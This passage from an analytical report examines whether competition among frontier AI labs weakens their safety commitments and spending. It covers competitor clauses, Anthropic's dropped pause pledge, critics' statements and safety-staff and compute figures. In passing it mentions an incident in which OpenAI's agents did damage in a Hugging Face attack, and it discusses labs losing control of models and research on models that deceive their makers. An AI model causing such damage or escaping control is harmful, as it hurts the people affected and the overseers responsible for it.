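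The public record doesn't make clear who pays for the embedded teams. METR is the least dependent on the labs. It took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research speed, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million over six months, but it still needs the labs to give it access. Goodfire and Apollo have other commercial interests. Apollo sells a monitoring product, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which suggests it values its independence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could ease Karpf's worry that evaluators will end up applying for jobs at the lab.

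The labs had already disagreed with evaluators about publication. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more flexible. On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication. METR's bargaining may have contributed as much to Anthropic's better terms as competition with OpenAI did.

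OpenAI connected its program to the White House accord, under which companies must hire outside auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and notes that California sued the company the same week over safety incidents. Mowshowitz says nobody forced it. "Forced" is too strong, since the accord has no penalties, but the accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

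The public promise therefore spread within hours, but the more demanding step of giving evaluators access has spread only partly. Apollo's four months should end around March 2027. If OpenAI then widens evaluators' access toward what METR has at Anthropic, without a law requiring it, the theory of a race to the top will look considerably stronger. It would also look stronger if Google or SpaceXAI, which made no such promise in September, offered more than the outside auditor that the accord requires.

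### Promises that depend on competitors

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety policy or pledge that makes a lab's precautions depend on what its rivals do. An early one called for restraint. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that was close to artificial general intelligence, and suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would still have to judge the other project safety-conscious enough, which is hard to imagine between companies whose leaders trust each other as little as Altman and Amodei do.

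Later clauses mostly permit a lab to do less if other developers do less. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

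OpenAI attached conditions to this. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

By April 2025, all three leading labs had an exception in their safety policies. They may have copied one another, but no public document shows it, and their lawyers and policy staff could easily have reached the same argument separately. Still, Anthropic had its exception early, which is awkward for its theory that it could spread safety policies to other labs.

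### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than its rivals' in one respect. Its safety levels "implicitly" required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy tied each level of capability to the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the unilateral pledge to pause.

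Anthropic was open about why it changed its commitment. One executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported. The company also cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. This admission is more credible than most company statements because it goes against the interest of Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful lab. It is strong evidence that rivalry changed a written commitment.

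Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the most careless developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company therefore gave up its pledge in anticipation of what rivals might do.

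Anthropic also writes that its previous policy applied regardless of what other developers did. This slightly oversimplifies the policy, because the 2024 footnote already allowed an exception to the pledge. In 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge instead of waiting to use the exception.

In two cases, Anthropic weakened the policy without mentioning competitors. In October 2024, it lengthened the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that three months left staff too little time to improve their methods. In May 2025, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said theft by such insiders didn't matter much for the dangers in question, but the timing is suspicious, because it released Claude Opus 4 eight days later.

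The 2026 version also adds other requirements. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, share unredacted copies with at least 200 employees, and in some cases submit them to outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, though it says these are "not hard commitments." Roughly, Anthropic now promises less about what it will do and more about what it will disclose. The disclosure has had some value, since METR's finding that Anthropic might already have passed its threshold for automated research came from a review of one of these reports.

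### What Anthropic promises now

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic will respond to its rivals.

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
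- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- One competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's promise to match a better precaution turns the race to the top into a formal commitment to copy other labs. But the appendix has a large gap, because it requires no delay if the AI race is close and even one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic would then only "strongly consider" pausing, as in every case the appendix doesn't cover.

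Anthropic may be in that gap now. It defines "highly capable" by the same threshold for automated research that METR says its models may already have crossed. It can hardly claim clear evidence that no rival will catch up soon, since Amodei says leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If SpaceXAI, which received a failing grade in July, is close to such a model, Anthropic would also struggle to show that every competitor is careful. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Embedded evaluators at several labs could supply some of that information.

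Anthropic can still hold back voluntarily, as it did when it postponed a training run. But the appendix contains no promise to rivals that Anthropic will wait if they do.

### Whether such exceptions make sense

The argument for competitor clauses is strongest when the risk is deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help building a biological weapon needs only one capable model without good safeguards. If such a model is available, another lab adds little safety by refusing the same requests, and it may lose customers whose legitimate questions its filters block.

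It is weaker for accidents, because one lab can lower the total risk even if its rivals change nothing. Suppose four labs each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of losing control of a model. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent. If one lab eliminates its own risk, the total falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate events like the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents did damage regardless of how carefully Google was testing its own.

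A lab that pauses alone might also lose influence, as Anthropic argues. If a more careless lab took its place, the added risk could outweigh the reduction in risk from pausing. The strength of this argument depends on how much safer the lab is than its replacement, which every lab has an interest in overstating.

The main danger of these clauses is that one lab's exception can trigger the next. Suppose five labs could each use an expensive safeguard. The first never adopts it. The second drops it once one rival lacks it, the third once two do, the fourth once three do, and the fifth once four do. The second lab therefore drops the safeguard, which leads the third to drop it, and so on until no lab has it. If the second lab had tolerated one rival without the safeguard, all but the first lab would have kept it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this pattern in 1978, using the example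 of a crowd deciding whether to riot.

The exact wording of these exceptions therefore matters. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the lab that triggered the change would keep a chain of exceptions from lowering standards to the worst lab's level. Requiring a public announcement also lets rivals check whether the excuse is real. Google DeepMind's looser wording and Anthropic's decision to act on a prediction offer less protection, because a lab can predict bad behavior by its rivals at any time.

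Defenders of the clauses can reply that an unconditional promise is worth little if the lab will break it under pressure, and that saying so in advance is more honest. But Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, other labs have little reason to try. No public evidence shows that a rival has cited Anthropic's change to justify weakening its own policy, though it would be an obvious precedent.

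According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The labs may have been copying one another, but they may equally have been responding to the same large customer.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers wrote that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first," and uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They called the company "not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power."

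The signatories are an unusual mix that includes AI safety researchers, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). They presumably disagree about remedies too, so the statement is stronger evidence that they distrust Anthropic than that they support any particular rule. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed, although Anthropic was in early talks with his company about becoming an evaluator.

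The center's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accompanied three charges, which hold up to different degrees.

The charge that Anthropic is racing is well supported. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. OpenAI is also pursuing automated research, but the signers say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

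The signers also say that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges." Anthropic did weaken them, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which it announced and explained. The word better describes how Anthropic dropped its promise to define a fourth safety level, because it didn't flag that change in the main version history on its website.

The center says Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills in California and New York, but Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped pass transparency laws in both states. Both can be true, because a company can oppose one bill or bargain for a weaker version of it while supporting another.

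Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and no direct reply was known by early December. Its answers to earlier critics suggest what it might say. In September it told reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October, Amodei answered Nathan Calvin by listing decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations had left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic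 had "made many mistakes" but that its record validated the strategy.

If labs adopt safety practices because it improves their reputation, dropping those practices should hurt them. Investors didn't punish Anthropic, whose share sale was the largest on record. Researchers choosing an employer might, and they matter more to Amodei's theory. But the campaign could also lead other labs to make fewer promises, since that may be the easiest way to avoid being called hypocrites. SpaceXAI ranks lower on safety and has promised less, yet no comparable coalition has formed against it.

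## Whether rivalry changes how much labs invest in safety

A lab can keep its written safety commitments while giving safety a shrinking share of its resources, because those commitments mostly cover tests and safeguards, not budgets. If competition reduces investment in safety, it may do so when a manager gives scarce chips to a product team instead of a safety experiment. Outsiders rarely see such choices, and no frontier lab is known to publish regular figures on its safety spending, so the evidence consists of a few company statements, some grades from outside groups and accounts from former employees.

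### What counts as investment

A lab can invest staff, computing power, money and its leaders' attention in safety, and each is hard to measure. A count of safety staff can miss engineers on product teams who make models harder to trick. A safety budget can grow without paying for more work, because competition for researchers has pushed up salaries. Computing power is easier to measure, since a lab's records show how much each job used, but someone still has to decide which jobs count as safety work.

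A lab's measured safety share can vary greatly depending on what counts as safety. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it added in the summer of 2026 takes about a sixth of the computing power used for monitoring and the monitored work combined. That computing power counts toward the safety share only if monitoring is treated as a safety measure rather than an ordinary cost of running AI agents.

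The attention senior leaders give to safety can't be measured directly. The nearest substitute is whether anyone can stop a release without being overruled by executives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. It also notes that outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

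A lab can give safety researchers more computing power while giving them a smaller share of the total. If a lab gives them 100 of its 1,000 chips one year and 240 of its 4,000 chips the next, they have 2.4 times as many chips, but their share has fallen from 10 percent to 6. The lab can then truthfully announce a record investment in safety, even if a critic is right that safety has become a smaller part of its work.

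Frontier labs are growing about that fast. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A safety budget that doubled over that year would have shrunk by almost half relative to this spending.

A lab's total spending on safety matters more for how much safety research gets done, but the share of its spending that goes to safety is a better test of the effect of rivalry. A growing company can spend more on everything, whereas competition should affect how it divides its spending. The share should be calculated from research spending only. Otherwise, a surge in Claude usage would increase spending on serving customers and make it look as if safety had been cut.

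### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It said that over four years it would use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would do the work.

Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

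Fortune's sources said it was unclear whether OpenAI's Superalignment team should get its promised computing power in equal amounts each year or mostly near the end. The promise was also limited to 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured "to date," meaning by mid-2023. If the company later had five times as much computing power, the full promised amount would be only 4 percent of the new total.

The reports are good evidence that safety lost out to other uses of the chips, since Leike was in a position to know and several other people gave similar accounts. They are weaker evidence that rivalry was the cause. Leike blamed "shiny products," which OpenAI built partly to stay ahead of Google and Anthropic, but the company would have needed chips to serve ChatGPT's users even without a close competitor.

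OpenAI also lost safety staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had left. This is one person's count, and it doesn't show how many replacements OpenAI hired.

### What the labs disclosed in 2025 and 2026

| Lab | Safety staff | Computing power or money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No total; dozens moved to safety and security, more than 100 others moving (November 2026) | About 6 percent of research computing power in one week of July 2026 |
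| OpenAI | Teams named, no numbers (2026) | $7.5 million for outside alignment research (February 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | No number found | $5 million to $15 million a year for outside research, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Meta | Teams named, no numbers (2026) | No figure found |
| SpaceXAI | Four, when it was xAI (July 2025) | No figure found |

Anthropic has disclosed the most. It said in a blog post that safety received 12 percent of the computing power for AI-driven research, The Indian Express reports, compared with 6 percent for research as a whole. The company could therefore double its headline figure by counting only AI-driven research. Anthropic chose which week to measure and how to define safety, and it dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its computing power, so nobody outside the company has confirmed either figure.

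Six percent of Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first half of 2026 would be about $540 million. The true amount must be lower if the week was typical, because much of the bill pays for serving customers. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers urged companies to spend a much larger share, at least a third of their AI research budgets, on safety and ethical use.

The share may have risen since July. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by late November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). More than 100 people are still moving, including some of the company's senior technical leaders, which is one of the few public signs of what a lab's senior staff are focusing on.

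These moves are stronger evidence than a new hiring target would be, because capability teams lose the same people that safety teams gain. But Anthropic hasn't said how many technical staff it has in these areas. If 150 people moved, the safety share would rise by 10 percentage points in a technical staff of 1,500, but by only 3 in a staff of 5,000. Some of the people who moved will also protect model weights and trade secrets from theft. That work reduces the danger of a stolen model, but a company that cared only about profit would want it too.

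Anthropic has also published some counts of the work it has done. Mathur reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that it expanded a search for incidents to about 481 million transcripts. AI did much of the work of finding the flaws, and probably of reading the transcripts, so these counts are weak evidence of how many people or chips Anthropic assigned to the work.

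OpenAI's clearest dollar figure for safety spending is its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. That equals about two hours of OpenAI's 2026 revenue. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion within a year. That money covers health as well as "AI resilience," and OpenAI didn't give the split in its answer to the Future of Life Institute's company survey.

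The Future of Life Institute has asked AI companies how many full-time technical staff work on safety research. According to the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI reported in July 2025 that it had three people in one team and one in another. OpenAI said it had several teams but gave no number. The Chinese lab Zhipu, now called Z.ai, said the information was confidential.

In December 2025, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 safety staff, according to the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In 2026 it reported "10+." The lower figure may not reflect a cut, because the first answer covered three teams, including one that did general post-training, and the second covered only a safety center. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams in both surveys but didn't say how many people were on them. This is a little surprising, since a lab that wanted recruits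 to know it had the largest safety staff would have a reason to publish the number.

### What grades and paper counts measure

The *AI Safety Index* is the most systematic comparison of labs over time. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators until June 3. The indicators covered six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

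Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4). OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. No company scored above a D+ on "existential safety," which covers plans and research for keeping very capable AI under control.

These grades mostly reflect what companies do and disclose, not what they spend. Of the 37 indicators, ten concern information sharing and only two come close to measuring investment. Those two cover published safety research and support for outside researchers. The institute says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and can't verify companies' claims. It also says it can't assess spending on the security of model weights because labs rarely disclose it. A lab could therefore improve its grade by publishing more about its safety program without changing the program.

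xAI's fall from a D to an F shows how hard the two are to separate. The company didn't return the 2026 survey, after answering the previous ones. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, but part of the reason may be that xAI stopped supplying any. Its last reported number was only four, though, so the low grade is probably not just a matter of silence.

OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions, and Meta was the only company to move up. These shifts may partly reflect changes in the assessment, since the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. The index also starts from the assumption that competition is harmful, so low grades can't confirm that it is. A short summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes it as a way to counterbalance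 competitive pressures that may reward profit over safety.

Counts of published research measure effort more closely. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled a list of labs' papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, and the institute extended it from July 2025 to the end of May 2026. The list includes work on how models work internally and on detecting deception, but leaves out model cards and papers on factual errors.

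| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three leading labs published 22 such papers in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025, while competition among them was intensifying. This counts against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety research outright. Safety research could still have shrunk relative to the labs' size. For example, the number of these papers from Anthropic nearly doubled in 2025, while its revenue grew twelvefold.

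The counts are rough, since a paper that needed a week on one computer counts the same as one that needed thousands of chips. Papers also appear long after a lab pays for the work, which may be why OpenAI had its highest count in 2024, the year it dissolved the Superalignment team. Rivalry can also change what a lab publishes without changing what it researches. A lab might keep a useful safety method secret because it also improves the product, or publish a minor one to impress recruits.

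### What departing researchers say

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition leads every frontier company to "underinvest in safety" because none of them can risk falling behind. He said that many safety researchers feel trapped because if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them. He also thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

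Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

Both men saw the work from inside and describe the same cause, but neither published a budget, a headcount or an example of a safety project that lost its funding to meet a rival's launch. "Underinvest" means spending less than the danger requires, so Benton could be right even if Anthropic's safety spending and its share of total spending were both rising, as long as the risk was rising faster. He was about to join METR, which would benefit from more demand for outside checks, though his view of the risk could equally be why he chose to work there.

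The companies didn't address the numbers in their replies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded immediately to ETV Bharat about Coxon. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Senior employees rarely admit such things, and his admission makes it harder to dismiss the departing researchers as disgruntled.

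Amodei's November announcement of staff moves was the closest thing to numerical evidence on whether rivalry changes how much labs invest in safety. The moves may have been a response to the resignations, but Anthropic's own security incidents and upcoming training run were also reasons to move people.

### Pressure, beliefs or customers

Lab leaders agree that competitive pressure exists. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real." Altman and Brockman argued that without common rules a cautious company would lose to less careful ones, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. So the pressure could plausibly hold down safety spending at every lab.

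Rivalry doesn't easily explain why labs differ in how much they invest in safety. Anthropic published 46 safety papers and xAI published none, though they compete in the same race. xAI started in 2023, years behind its rivals, and a lab trying to catch up may feel it can spare less for safety. But Anthropic was also behind for most of its history, and it published safety research throughout.

The theory that founders' beliefs explain how much labs invest in safety fits Anthropic well. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before he had a company to promote. But the theory fits xAI badly, because although Musk has warned about AI for longer than almost any other lab leader, his company reported having four safety staff. Believing in the danger evidently isn't enough to make a founder pay for a large safety team. A founder who thinks only he can be trusted with AI may conclude that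 building it quickly is safer than spending more on safety.

What founders tell investors is further evidence of what they believe. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, either the founders are less committed than they say elsewhere, or they expected investors to dislike the commitment. The second would be a form of competitive pressure, since labs compete for capital.

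Customers could also pay for safety. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, which gives it a good reason to pay for security, reliability and privacy. Few customers ask for research on whether future models might deceive their makers. Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety investments are unclear. It was about to sell shares, so it would have had a strong reason to say these investments were profitable if it could show that.

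Beliefs therefore seem to best explain Anthropic's long-term research, and customer demand seems to best explain some of its practical work. Wealth may also matter. The three labs with the highest grades are among the richest and most advanced, and a company with billions in revenue can more easily afford to employ people who don't build products. There are too few labs to separate these influences using published totals alone.

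### What labs would have to publish

Measuring the effect of rivalry would require figures frequent enough to compare with competitors' launches, and definitions that stay the same from year to year. Each quarter, a lab would need to report:

- the share of its research computing power that went to safety, divided into alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse, monitoring and security;
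- its technical staff by main team, with hires, departures and transfers in both directions;
- its spending on outside research and evaluation, separate from work by its own staff;
- how much computing power safety teams requested, how much they received and how long they waited;
- how often safety staff recommended a delay, and how often executives overruled them.

The fourth item would have settled the argument about OpenAI's 20 percent promise. It is also the most relevant to deciding how much to invest in safety, because it shows what safety researchers could have done with more resources.

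Suppose a competitor launches a strong coding model. In the next quarter, Lab A, which earns most of its money from coding, cuts the share of its resources that goes to safety from 6 percent to 4 percent. Lab B, which earns little from coding, cuts its share from 6 percent to 5.5 percent. Something that affected both labs, such as a chip shortage, probably explains half a point of Lab A's cut, which leaves about 1.5 points to attribute to the launch. One such case could be a coincidence, but the same pattern after ten launches would be strong evidence that rivalry reduces investment in safety. If Lab A's share stayed level or rose after each launch, that would be strong evidence against it.

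Labs would have an incentive to relabel ordinary work as safety once people compared the figures. Embedded evaluators could guard against this by checking how the lab had classified a random sample of computing jobs. Labs may also object that the figures would help competitors. That worry is reasonable for the total number of chips, but a percentage reveals much less, and Anthropic has already published one for a single week.
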